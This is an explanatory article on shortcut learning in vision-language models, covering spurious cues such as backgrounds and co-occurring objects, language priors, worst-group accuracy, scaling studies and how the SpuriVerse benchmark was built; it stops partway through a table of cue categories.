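# Shortcut learning in vision-language models and what debiased benchmarks reveal

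## What is a shortcut in a vision-language model?

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI system that takes both images and text as input. It can, for example, answer a question about a photograph or pick the caption that fits it best. Shortcut learning is the tendency of such models, and of machine-learning systems generally, to base an answer on something that is only correlated with it. In an example from *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a model is asked about the weather in an image of a person holding an umbrella in visible sunlight, and the umbrella misleads it into guessing that it is rainy. The paper's benchmark, SpuriVerse, collects 124 such misleading associations from the mistakes of one strong model, OpenAI's GPT-4o.

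In the umbrella picture, the sunlight is the core feature, the part of the image that determines the answer. The umbrella is a spurious cue because it often accompanies rain but does not establish whether it is raining. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on spurious cues and fails when they no longer accompany the answer. Such a rule can be sensible, since in a photograph with no sky the umbrella may be the best evidence available. Yang and colleagues therefore look for associations that are strong but unreliable, without requiring them to be irrelevant. The shortcut becomes a problem when the model relies on the umbrella even though the picture shows sunlight.

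The problem is older than VLMs. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained an image classifier on chest X-rays from two hospital systems, one where 34.2% of the X-rays were labelled as pneumonia and one where 1.2% were. On new X-rays from the same two systems, it reached an AUC of 0.931 (the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance). On X-rays from a third system, it reached 0.815. Ranking patients by hospital alone, without using the image, gave 0.861 on the first two systems. Later accounts of this study often mention a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the X-ray. Zech and colleagues saw the token's influence in a separate network trained to identify the hospital, and most other regions of the image could also be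 used to identify it. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built Waterbirds by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds, so that 95% of the training waterbirds appeared against water and 95% of the landbirds against land. They also tested hair colour classification on CelebA, an existing collection of celebrity faces, where blond men were the rare group, with 1,387 of 162,770 training pictures. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, then gave a general account of shortcuts that covered the pneumonia case and many others.

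That account depends on the difference between two ways of testing. Researchers usually split one collection of data at random, train on one part and test on the other, so both parts follow the same distribution. A model that relies on a shortcut passes this test but fails under distribution shift, when the test data differ systematically from the training data. Geirhos and colleagues show this with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. Three rules fit these pictures equally well: one based on shape, one on the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) and one on position. All three would also do equally well on any test drawn from the same collection. When the researchers moved the shapes around, accuracy dropped to random guessing, so the network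 had learned position. Because that rule worked on the original pictures, Geirhos and colleagues describe a failure to generalise "in the intended direction". They concede that the intention is human, since nothing in the training pictures favours shape.

### How the two kinds of model work

A contrastive VLM scores how well an image and a caption match. The standard example is CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*). CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and each turns its input into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. In each batch of N = 32,768 pairs, training pushes the embeddings of the N true pairs closer together and those of the N² − N false pairings apart. Closeness is measured by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle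 between two embeddings.

To classify a new picture, the user writes one caption per category, such as "a photo of a waterbird" and "a photo of a landbird". The model chooses the caption whose embedding is closest to the image's:

$$f(x) = \arg\max_{c}\ \cos\big(\phi_I(x),\ \phi_T(t_c)\big)$$

Here x is the image, t_c is the caption for category c, and φ_I and φ_T are the image and text encoders. This rule does not isolate the bird, because the image embedding summarises the whole picture. If captions about gulls mostly came with photographs of the sea, the sea can raise the gull caption's score even when the image contains no gull.

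A generative VLM answers in text. Most current ones share a template that Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit (2025), in *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Vision-Language Models*, describe as an image encoder, a connector and a language model. The encoder cuts the image into a grid of patches, for instance 14 by 14 pixels each, and turns every patch into a vector. The connector, often just a linear projection, converts these vectors into the form in which the language model receives words. The language model then takes the converted patches together with the question and writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. *Vision Inference Former* (2026) puts the last step as a formula:

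$$p(o_l \mid o_{<l}, Z) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_o h_l)$$

Z is the image and question joined into one sequence, o_{<l} is the answer so far, and h_l is the language model's internal state at that point. The matrix W_o turns this state into a score for every possible next token, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

According to the *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026), the image encoder is typically pretrained, while developers create a new connector for each language model and train the connector and language model together. Most of these encoders are CLIP-type models, as Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit note, so a generative VLM can inherit associations its encoder learned from captions. The language model adds its own associations, learned from text that far exceeds the image data used to train the whole system.

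This second set is the language prior: what a model expects the answer to be from its knowledge of text, before the image has any influence. In the example of Long, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding*, the picture shows a green banana, the question is what colour it is, and the model answers "yellow". *Residual Decoding* (2026) defines the prior as P(y | x), the probability of answer y given only the text x. This equals the average of the model's answers over all the images that might have come with that text. Dividing the probability with the image v by the probability without it gives the image's own contribution:

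$$\frac{P(y \mid v, x)}{P(y \mid x)}$$

An image can affect a model's prediction even when the model gives the wrong answer favored by its prior. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the text alone gives "yellow" a probability of 0.90 and "green" 0.05, and that adding the picture of the green banana changes these to 0.80 and 0.15. The image triples the probability of the right answer, but the model still answers "yellow".

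A text shortcut is a shortcut that needs only the question and the answer options. It can come from the language prior or from patterns in a benchmark's answers. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) give an example of each in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*. A model can answer "How tall is the refrigerator?" from general knowledge of refrigerators. In one benchmark, over half of the counting questions have the answer "2", a pattern that a model can learn only from the test itself or from training data made in the same way.

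### Errors that are not shortcuts

A wrong answer alone does not show that a model is using a shortcut. The model might be unable to tell sunshine from rain in any picture, so removing the umbrella would not help. To distinguish these possibilities, Yang and colleagues asked the same question, with the same right answer, about ten generated pictures with the cue and ten without it. They kept a case only if at least one of three models scored at least 30 percentage points higher without the cue. A model that answers correctly when there is no umbrella can evidently recognise sunshine, so its errors on the other pictures need a different explanation.

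Hallucination is harder to distinguish from a shortcut. A hallucination is plausible text about things that the image does not contain. A shortcut is a rule for reaching outputs, and ordinary testing doesn't expose it because most of those outputs are correct. When the rule fails, the result may well be a hallucination, such as a description of rain on a sunny day. Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit report research that traces hallucination to excessive reliance on the language prior, with the image having less influence as the answer grows longer. That makes the prior a shared cause of shortcuts and hallucinations. But either can occur without the other. If a model counts six chairs as seven because the picture is blurred, it has stated something untrue about the image without using a shortcut. A model that correctly calls a banana yellow may have used a shortcut without hallucinating.

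### How to measure reliance on shortcuts

Accuracy, the share of correct answers, means little without the chance level, the score expected from picking options at random. With four options, chance is 25%. In SpuriVerse it is 40.7%, so many of the questions must offer fewer than four. A score clearly below chance indicates that something is drawing the model's answers towards the wrong option, because random guessing would score higher.

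Blind accuracy is the score a model gets when the images are withheld, and it varies widely between benchmarks. Brown and colleagues found that the August 2024 version of GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions in MMMU, a knowledge-heavy benchmark, without the images. On the 540-image benchmark from *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), which is designed to keep the question from giving away the answer, the open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) fell to between 1% and 9% without the image. Blind accuracy also depends on how replies are scored. Brown and colleagues counted a reply with no readable option as wrong, and most such replies were refusals, so a model can score below chance just by declining to guess.

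The vision-blind gap is a model's accuracy with images minus its accuracy without them. LLaVA-Video-7B, an open video model, scored 36.7 with vision and 25.9 without it on VSI-Bench, a set of questions about sizes, distances and positions in filmed rooms. The gap is 10.8 points, and the model could get well over half of its score from the text alone. A wide gap suggests that a model relies less on text shortcuts, but it doesn't rule out visual ones. A model that infers rain from umbrellas can't do so without the image, so the gap includes any accuracy it gains from that shortcut.

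For visual cues the usual measure is worst-group accuracy. It requires labels for both the right answer and the cue, and each combination of the two forms a group g with its own set of test pictures D_g. The measure is the accuracy in the group where the model does worst:

$$\mathrm{WGA}(f) = \min_{g}\ \frac{1}{|D_g|} \sum_{(x,y)\in D_g} \mathbf{1}[f(x)=y]$$

The bracketed term is 1 when the model's answer f(x) equals the correct answer y, and 0 otherwise. A hypothetical test of 1,000 pictures, split 95 to 5 as in Waterbirds, shows how it works.

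| Group | Pictures | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 760 | 756 | 99.5% |
| Landbird on water | 40 | 32 | 80.0% |
| Waterbird on water | 190 | 186 | 97.9% |
| Waterbird on land | 10 | 6 | 60.0% |
| All pictures | 1,000 | 980 | 98.0% |

Average accuracy is 98.0% and worst-group accuracy is 60.0%. A rule that used only the background would classify 950 of the 1,000 pictures correctly, for an average of 95%, but would get every picture in two of the groups wrong. The average also depends on how the pictures are divided among the groups. If half of each kind of bird stood on each background, the same four group accuracies would average 87.6%.

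Real results are similar. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier with no language component, and got 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% in the worst group on Waterbirds. On CelebA the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. The Waterbirds network had fitted its training pictures perfectly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, so it had in effect memorised the exceptions without learning from them. A group that small gives a noisy estimate (in the table above, one picture of a waterbird on land changes the group's accuracy by ten points), so Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds in their test set and then weighted the average back to the training proportions.

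Worst-group accuracy can expose a cue only if someone has thought of it and labelled it. Where the labels exist, it can separate models that score almost the same on standard tests. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) reports it for 194 contrastive VLMs. One of its tests is UrbanCars, which has eight groups, one for each combination of car type, background and second object. The background and the second object can each mislead a model about the car type. ViT-SO400M-14-SigLIP-384 and ViT-bigG-14-worldwide-378 score 83.1% and 83.0% on ImageNet, the standard test of object recognition, but their worst-group accuracies on UrbanCars are 86.4% and 31.2%.

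## Why do models trained on web-scale data still learn shortcuts?

The star-and-moon network learned position because its training pictures only showed stars in two of the corners. Contrastive VLMs train on more varied data, in some cases more than ten billion image-text pairs, but adding pictures from the same source does not change how often two things appear together. If nine in ten rainy photographs contain an umbrella, a billion photographs only give a more precise estimate of that proportion than a million do, and a model gains just as much by learning the association.

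### What appears together on the web

Captions give a rough record of which things share a picture. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) measures this with pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words appear in the same caption with how often they would do so by chance:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(a,b) = \log \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

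Here p(a) and p(b) are the shares of captions containing each word, and p(a,b) is the share containing both. The researchers generated images of many pairs of things and used them to test CLIP models trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned web images. Accuracy followed PMI closely (r = 0.97), with a gap of 14% between the 5% of images with the highest PMI and the 5% with the lowest. PMI already accounts for how common each word is, so the rarity of an object can't explain the gap. These models have more trouble recognising even a common object when it appears with something it is rarely paired with in captions.

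Backgrounds show the same pattern. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) took animals that a CLIP model recognises well on one background and badly on another. They searched for each animal in LAION-5B, a larger collection of the same kind, and counted the backgrounds in the top 100 results. They found 17 polar bears on snow and one on grass, and 78 African hunting dogs on grass and three among trees. For 36 of the 44 animals they list, the background on which the model did better was also the more common one. The counts are small, and there are exceptions. Arctic foxes, for example, appeared slightly more often on grass, yet the model did better on snow. Frequency therefore explains most but not all of the pattern.

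These associations appear even on tests the models weren't trained for. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that OpenAI's CLIP correctly classifies 88.3% of the waterbirds in the Waterbirds dataset when they appear on water, but 70.1% when they appear on land. *Spurious Feature Eraser* (2024) reports that when CLIP has to tell spiders from crabs, it correctly classifies only about 42% of the spiders on a beach. This is below the 50% expected from guessing, so the beach must be biasing its answers towards crabs.

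### When context is the better evidence

Some invented numbers make the umbrella example exact. Suppose half of the training photographs show rain and half show sunshine, and umbrellas appear in 90% of the rainy ones and 10% of the sunny ones. The model reads the sunlight correctly 80% of the time, and its mistakes have nothing to do with umbrellas. It now gets a photograph with an umbrella and what looks like sunlight. The odds of rain are

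$$\frac{P(\text{rain}\mid \text{umbrella, sunlight})}{P(\text{sun}\mid \text{umbrella, sunlight})} = \frac{0.9 \times 0.2}{0.1 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.18}{0.08} = \frac{9}{4}$$

When an image shows an umbrella but the light suggests sunshine, rain has a probability of 69%, so answering "rain" minimises the expected loss, although it is wrong if the day is sunny. When there is no umbrella but the light suggests rain, sunshine has the same 69% probability. The model therefore does best to follow the umbrella whenever the two cues disagree, which means it can ignore the light altogether. This rule is 90% accurate in training but 50% accurate wherever umbrellas are unrelated to the weather.

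If the model reads sunlight correctly 95% of the time, the two products become 0.045 and 0.095. The odds are then 19 to 9 for sun, so the model now follows the light whenever the cues disagree.

| Rule | Accuracy in training | Accuracy where umbrellas are unrelated to weather |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the umbrella | 90% | 50% |
| Follow the light, read correctly 80% of the time | 80% | 80% |
| Follow the light, read correctly 95% of the time | 95% | 95% |

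The model switches from umbrellas to light at 90%, where reading the light becomes as reliable as looking for umbrellas. Beyond that point the shortcut no longer improves accuracy, so nobody has to remove it. With the better perception, an umbrella still raises the probability of rain from 5% to 32%, but that is not enough to change the answer. Relying on context is therefore rational when perception is weak. A model that read the light with 80% accuracy and ignored umbrellas would lose ten points of training accuracy for a benefit that would not show up in any training picture.

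### What the contrastive loss leaves open

For image i in a batch of N image-caption pairs, the usual contrastive loss is

$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}$$

where s_ij is the cosine similarity between image i and caption j, and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss separates close scores. The loss is small once s_ii, the image's similarity to its own caption, is well above the others. Nothing in the formula depends on which part of the image made it so. If a photograph of a gull shares its batch with kitchens, bicycles and portraits, the sea is enough to pick out the right caption. A batch of 32,768 pairs will contain other seascapes, so there the model needs something more, perhaps the bird. But the sea still rules out most of the captions, and the loss gives the model no reason to drop it.

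Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, added a meaningless identifier to each image and the same identifier to its captions, then fine-tuned CLIP and trained a smaller model, VSE++, from scratch. Both models came to rely mainly on the identifiers and suppressed much of what the captions described. The identifiers were perfectly reliable and very easy to detect, so the experiment shows that the training loss permits this behaviour, not that it usually happens. Ordinary captions can allow a milder version. If one caption of a picture mentions "a couple of boats and a red car" and another mentions a couple of boats and a car on a street, an embedding that records only boats and a car fits both, so the colour and the street can drop out. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021) reaches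 a similar conclusion about contrastive training in general. Changing the matching task changes which features a model learns, but learning one feature better often means learning another less well.

Wang and colleagues prove a stronger result for a simplified CLIP with linear encoders. Each picture has a core feature with mean μ_inv = 1 and standard deviation σ_inv, and a spurious cue with mean μ_spu and standard deviation σ_spu. The cue agrees with the label with probability p_spu, which is close to 1. If the cue is strong enough, specifically μ_spu ≥ (σ_inv² + 2)/2, then on pictures where the cue and the label disagree the error is, up to a vanishing term, at least 1 − Φ(κ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and

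$$\kappa = \frac{v + 2 - m}{\sqrt{v(1+v)^2 + \sigma_{spu}^2(m-1)^2}}$$

Here v is σ_inv² and m is 2μ_spu·p_spu. With σ_inv = 1, σ_spu = 0.5, μ_spu = 2 and p_spu taken as 1, κ is −1/2.5 = −0.4, and the model misclassifies at least 65.5% of the pictures where the cue conflicts with the core feature. A companion bound puts its accuracy at 97.7% or more when the two agree. The theorem assumes that the cue is stronger in the image than the core feature and almost always appears with it, an assumption that fits a polar bear on snow better than an umbrella.

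Contrastive training is no worse in this respect than ordinary training on class labels. Wang and colleagues compared the two on coloured handwritten digits, varying how well shape and colour each predicted the label. With two classes, when shape predicted the label 75% of the time and colour 90%, accuracy after reversing the colours was 16.4% for contrastive training and 17.1% for supervised training. When shape was 90% predictive and colour 75%, the accuracies were 81.9% and 80.2%. The choice of loss changed accuracy by less than two points, while the relative reliability of the cues changed it by more than 60, as the umbrella calculation suggests. A class label also doesn't specify which feature matters. In Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026), *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, a network trained on the labels alone correctly classifies 95.3% of landbirds on land but only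 12.5% of waterbirds on land.

When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on objects against coloured backgrounds, captions that named both the object and the colour gave no real gain in robustness over standard supervised fine-tuning, even though naming the background separately could in principle help.

### A language model that learned from text first

The language prior is another source of shortcuts in a generative VLM. It is in place before the model receives any images, and it changes what the model can learn from later visual training. The usual loss for a correct answer with probability p is −ln p, and each training step raises the answer's score in proportion to 1 − p. In the earlier banana example, the text alone gives "yellow" a probability of 0.90, so a photograph of a yellow banana has a loss of only 0.11, and 1 − p is 0.10. For a model that gave ten colours equal probability,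 the same photograph would have a loss of 2.30, and 1 − p would be 0.90.

Ordinary pictures make up nearly all of the training data, but training on them does little to make the model connect the colour in the image with the colour in its answer. A picture of a green banana would have a much stronger effect (if the model gives "green" a probability of 0.05, the gradient on that answer's logit has a magnitude of 0.95), but green bananas are rare in photographs for the same reason they are rare in text. This argument follows from the form of the loss, not from an experiment. The size of the effect in a real model depends on how many of its training questions have answers that the text doesn't already suggest.

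### Features that are easy to extract

The umbrella calculation assumes that training finds the best rule available. Networks in fact depart from it, and they do so in a consistent direction. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate two properties of a feature. Predictivity is how often the feature points to the right label. Availability is how easily a model can extract it from the input. Some reliance on a spurious cue is statistically optimal when it correlates with the core feature, so they subtract that amount and count only the excess as shortcut bias:

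$$\text{bias} = \text{reliance}_{\text{model}} - \text{reliance}_{\text{optimal}}$$

In one study, researchers built artificial data from two hidden features and made one easier to extract by amplifying it in the input. When each feature predicted the label 90% of the time, networks preferred the amplified one. With enough amplification, they preferred it even when it was less predictive than the other feature. Deeper networks had a larger bias, while linear models had almost none. The same effect appeared in pictures of a circle and a square whose colours each indicated the label. A ResNet-18 image classifier relied more on the larger shape, and when the difference in size was large enough, it did so even if the larger shape was less predictive. This may help explain why models rely on backgrounds, which usually cover more of a photograph than the object does.

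For a very wide network with one hidden layer, Hermann and colleagues derive how the two properties trade off. Let a be a feature's amplification and μ its strength, where the predictivity is Φ(μ). The network is more sensitive to the shortcut than to the core feature when

$$a_s\,\mu_s > a_c\,\mu_c$$

A core feature that is right 90% of the time has μ = 1.28, and a shortcut that is right 85% of the time has μ = 1.04. The shortcut therefore dominates once its amplification is about 1.24 times that of the core feature. The derivation relies on several approximations, and the exact threshold should not be applied to a large VLM, but it shows that a shortcut can dominate a more reliable feature if it is modestly more available.

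Hermann and colleagues trained networks on versions of Waterbirds in which the bird predicted the label 99% of the time and the background less often. The networks were much more sensitive to the background than an optimal classifier. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background or removing the background's colour all improved accuracy on birds shown against mismatched backgrounds, even though none of these changes made the bird a better predictor of the label.

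Researchers are less sure what makes a feature easy. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) lists several answers from work on this "simplicity bias". Easy features may be those that vary slowly across the input, those that a model with few parameters can learn, or those that a simple linear readout can find in an untrained network. Speed of learning is also an incomplete guide to which features are easy. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) tested two shortcuts in Waterbirds and found that, early in training, the network learned one faster than the true label and the other more slowly. It also found that a shortcut's measured availability rises with its correlation to the label, which makes the two properties harder to separate in real pictures than in artificial ones.

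### Do larger models or better data help?

If weak perception were the main cause, larger models should rely on context less, because they recognise objects better. Sarridis and colleagues tested this on the same 194 public models, which have between 63 million and 3.6 billion parameters and were trained on 24 datasets. CelebA has one labelled spurious cue, the person's gender, and UrbanCars has two, the background and an added object. Each UrbanCars image shows a car pasted onto an urban or country scene with a second object, such as a traffic light or a cow. The model has to match the car to captions like "sedan" or "pickup". They then computed rank correlations, which are 1 when two orderings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated.

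| Property of the model | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Image resolution | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Patch size | −0.60 | −0.38 | −0.22 |
| Number of image patches | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| Size of training set | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Parameter count goes with better recognition, and to a lesser degree with better worst-group accuracy on CelebA. On UrbanCars the relationship is gone.

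A model that can resist one misleading cue may fail when two appear together. Suppose, in the umbrella example, that puddles also appear in 90% of rainy and 10% of sunny photographs, and that the model reads the light correctly 95% of the time. If a photograph has an umbrella and apparent sunlight but no puddles, the odds are 19 to 1 for sun. If it has puddles as well, the odds are 81 to 19 for rain. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) reports this kind of compounding in a ResNet-50 trained on UrbanCars. The network scores 98.5% on pictures like those in training. Its score falls by 8.3 points with a conflicting background, 10.1 with a conflicting object and 61.4 with both, and its worst-group accuracy is 20.0%.

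Sarridis and colleagues also find that parameter count correlates more strongly with accuracy when the context is right. Across their models, the correlation is 0.52 for UrbanCars pictures in which both context cues agree with the car, and 0.16 for those in which both conflict. For training-set size, the correlations are nearly equal, at 0.53 and 0.54. Sarridis and colleagues suggest that larger models get better at exploiting context, which helps only when the context is right.

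A correlation across 194 models can mislead, because larger models also tend to be newer and to have better data. Sarridis and colleagues therefore found 11 sets of models that differ only in the size of the image encoder, which gave 26 comparisons between a smaller and a larger model. The larger model did better on ImageNet in 25 of them, by an average of 2.6 points. It scored an average of 0.6 points lower on CelebA and 4.2 points lower on UrbanCars, where it did better in 12 comparisons, worse in 13 and the same in one. The nine comparisons within Google's SigLIP and SigLIP2 families average a loss of about 15 points on UrbanCars, while the other 17 average a gain of about 1.5. These results are much stronger evidence that size does not reliably help on UrbanCars than that it hurts.

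The perception account has some support from models that process images in finer detail. Increasing the patch size from 16 by 16 pixels to 32 by 32 lowered worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars by an average of 6.8 points in seven matched pairs, and raising the resolution increased it by an average of 3.4 points in 25 comparisons. Neither change had a clear effect on CelebA, perhaps because a close-up of a face has few small details that bear on hair colour.

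Sarridis and colleagues' strongest conclusion is that data curation alone explains a 25-point gap on UrbanCars. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a filtered set of about two billion pairs, average 78.7% in the worst group, while models trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B, which they describe as unfiltered, average 54.1%. Their other results make this explanation hard to accept. Models trained on the filtered DataComp-1B and the unfiltered CommonPool-1B, which are the same size, both average 62.0%, even though the DataComp-1B models score 23 points higher on ImageNet. Models trained on MetaCLIP2-2.5B, which is also curated, average 49.7%. The models differ in architecture as well as data, and the scores for CommonCrawl-2.5B vary widely (a standard deviation of 18.7 points), so part of the 25-point gap probably comes from differences other than curation.

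The benefit of more data also looks uneven, with a clear gain for models that have had very little and no sign in these averages of a further gain above roughly a billion pairs. Models trained on the unfiltered CommonPool sets average 21.2% with 13 million pairs, 40.7% with 128 million, 62.0% with a billion and 60.8% with 12.8 billion. Those trained on LAION-400M and LAION-2B are only two points apart.

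The study has other limits. Many of the 194 models share an architecture or a training set, so they are not independent observations. CelebA consists of real photographs and UrbanCars of pasted ones, so the datasets differ in more than the number of cues. Using a different set of 80 caption templates also raised the correlation between parameter count and UrbanCars accuracy from 0.05 to 0.19. The overall trend remained, but a correlation this weak depends on choices unrelated to the models.

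### CounterAnimal and the comparison with ImageNet models

Wang and colleagues reach a different conclusion about size with CounterAnimal, a benchmark of unedited wildlife photographs. They collected 300 to 800 pictures per animal from iNaturalist, a site where people post sightings, removed the unclear ones and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They tested one CLIP model, a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M, and kept the animals for which its accuracy changed by more than five points with the background. For each of the 45 remaining animals, the easy group shows the background where the model was most accurate, and the hard group shows the one where it was least accurate. The model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% on grass, and 87.8% of vultures against the sky and 41.8% in trees.

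Across all the animals, this model's accuracy fell from 67.1% to 37.0%. Some of that drop is expected because the groups were chosen based on the model's own mistakes. But every other CLIP model in the main comparison also did worse on the hard group, by 9 to 24 points, so the backgrounds don't affect only this model. The table compares three of the CLIP models trained on LAION-2B that appear in both studies.

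| Image encoder, smallest to largest | UrbanCars worst group | CounterAnimal easy | CounterAnimal hard | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | 72.8% | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
| ViT-H/14 | 48.8% | 85.7% | 73.1% | 12.6 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 78.4% | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 |

Across these three models, the CounterAnimal drop shrinks steadily with size, but on UrbanCars the middle-sized model does far worse than the other two. The CounterAnimal photographs have one labelled cue and an animal that fills much of the frame, so better recognition can be enough to answer correctly. In UrbanCars, two cues can conflict with the car. The two results are compatible if larger models are better at both perception and using context, but no experiment has yet separated those effects in the same models.

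CounterAnimal tests the effect of data curation more cleanly. With a ViT-L/14 encoder, the accuracy drop is 16.0 points after training on LAION-2B and 10.2 after training on DFN-2B, a filtered dataset of similar size. With the smaller ViT-B/16, the drops are 20.0 and 14.4 points. More data alone did not help, since models trained on OpenAI's original 400 million pairs had slightly smaller drops than those trained on the larger LAION-2B.

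Generative VLMs inherit some of the problem. Wang and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4, two early open models built on CLIP-type encoders, 20 candidate names per animal. LLaVA's accuracy fell from 40.1% to 30.1% and MiniGPT-4's from 48.0% to 39.7%. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 lost more on the same task, 14.3 points, but started from a much higher accuracy. LLaVA lost a quarter of its correct answers, while MiniGPT-4 and the CLIP model each lost about a sixth.

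The most disputed result concerns CLIP's reputation for being much more robust than classifiers trained only on ImageNet, a set of about 1.2 million labelled pictures. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports that ImageNet models typically lose 12 points on ImageNetV2, a re-collected version of the ImageNet test, while CLIP models lose six. To find out why, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet pictures, then trained one model on the captions and another on the class labels of the same pictures. The captions brought no extra robustness. They conclude that CLIP's advantage comes almost entirely from its more diverse training pictures, with little or no contribution from language, the contrastive loss or the number of pictures. *Distributionally Robust Classification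 on a Data Budget* (2023) still called the cause an open question. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) found that the advantage fell significantly when CLIP's image encoder was kept fixed and only a final classification layer was trained on ImageNet.

CounterAnimal reverses the ranking, with a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet dropping by 10.0 points and the CLIP models with the same encoder dropping by 14.4 to 20.9. But when Wang and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark using the mistakes of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 instead of CLIP's, the ImageNet ViT-B/16 dropped by 18.4 points, more than the CLIP models from OpenAI (17.1) and trained on DFN-2B (14.6). Most of the other ImageNet models also did worse than comparable CLIP models on this version. *From What to How* (2025), which looked for spurious cues by examining CLIP's internal components, likewise found CLIP more robust to them than linear classifiers,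 and larger CLIP models more robust than smaller ones.

Each kind of model thus does worse on a test built from its own errors, as expected if the web and ImageNet contain different associations. However, switching the model used to build the test raised the ImageNet ViT-B/16's drop by more than eight points but changed the OpenAI model's by less than one. Web training seems to have made CLIP sensitive to a broad range of unusual backgrounds, including many that also cause errors in ImageNet models, while the ImageNet models' errors are concentrated in backgrounds that are unfamiliar because of their narrower training data.

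## Which visual cues mislead models, and how does SpuriVerse show it?

Waterbirds, UrbanCars and CounterAnimal each test a type of cue that the researchers chose in advance, usually the background. That works for a model with one task. A generative VLM answers questions about almost anything, so nobody could list every cue that might mislead it. Yang and colleagues therefore built SpuriVerse from mistakes that GPT-4o had already made.

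### From 55,911 questions to 124 cues

The questions come from four existing multiple-choice benchmarks: SEED-Bench, SEED-Bench-2, NaturalBench and A-OKVQA. GPT-4o answered 55,911 of them and got 11,225 wrong, about one in five. The researchers then showed GPT-4o each mistake with the correct answer and asked which features of the image might have caused it. This left 1,717 mistakes with a candidate cue. Human annotators reviewed them, corrected the cue where necessary and accepted 194.

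*Unbiased Visual Reasoning with Controlled Visual Inputs* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from SpuriVerse. The question is whether some men are assembling parts of a building. The picture shows scaffolding, and the men are dressed like construction workers. The open-weight model Qwen2.5-VL-7B answers "yes", but the correct answer is "no".

Because a plausible explanation can be wrong, Yang and colleagues tested each one on new pictures. For each of 194 cases, GPT-4o wrote two one-sentence descriptions of a scene, one with the cue and one without, keeping the original answer correct in both. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, made ten pictures from each description, for a total of 3,880 pictures at a cost of about $310. Annotators checked that the pictures showed what they should and edited the descriptions behind any that didn't.

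GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-VL-Max then answered the question for all 20 pictures. In symbols, the 30-point rule for keeping a case is

$$\max_{f \in F}\big[\mathrm{Acc}(f, G_i^{\text{core}}, s_i) - \mathrm{Acc}(f, G_i^{\text{spurious}}, s_i)\big] \ge 0.3$$

Here s_i is the question, F is the set of three models, and Acc is the share of pictures on which model f answers correctly. G^core is the ten pictures without the cue, and G^spurious is the ten with it. Because the formula takes the maximum over the models, it is enough for one of them to be affected.

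Of the 194 cases, 124 passed. Each contributes its original image, which Yang and colleagues call the anchor, and the ten generated pictures with the cue, for a total of 1,364 questions. The pictures without the cue were used only to select the cases.

These counts don't measure how often shortcuts cause errors. The 124 cases make up 1.1% of GPT-4o's mistakes, but a mistake could also drop out because nobody could name the cue or because the image generator couldn't draw the scene. The step from 11,225 to 1,717 is especially hard to interpret. In the prompt they print, Yang and colleagues tell GPT-4o that "the error is most likely due to spurious correlation" and ask for the top two attributes. They don't ask whether the statement is true, so it is unclear why the other 9,508 mistakes dropped out. GPT-4o could respond to a prompt like that with a cue for almost any error, so the evidence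 that the cues matter has to come from the human review and the generated pictures.

### Six kinds of cue

Yang and colleagues had GPT-4.5, a later OpenAI model, sort the 124 cases into categories, and then checked the labels by hand.

| Category | Example of a mistake |
|---|---|
| Visual predominance | Getting a person who sits in the corner wrong because another figure is jumping in the centre |
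| Object co-occurrence | Taking a person who is walking with ski poles to be skiing |
| Contextual cues | Taking a person to be wet because there is a lake nearby |
| Physical properties | Taking a scarf to be a stuffed toy |
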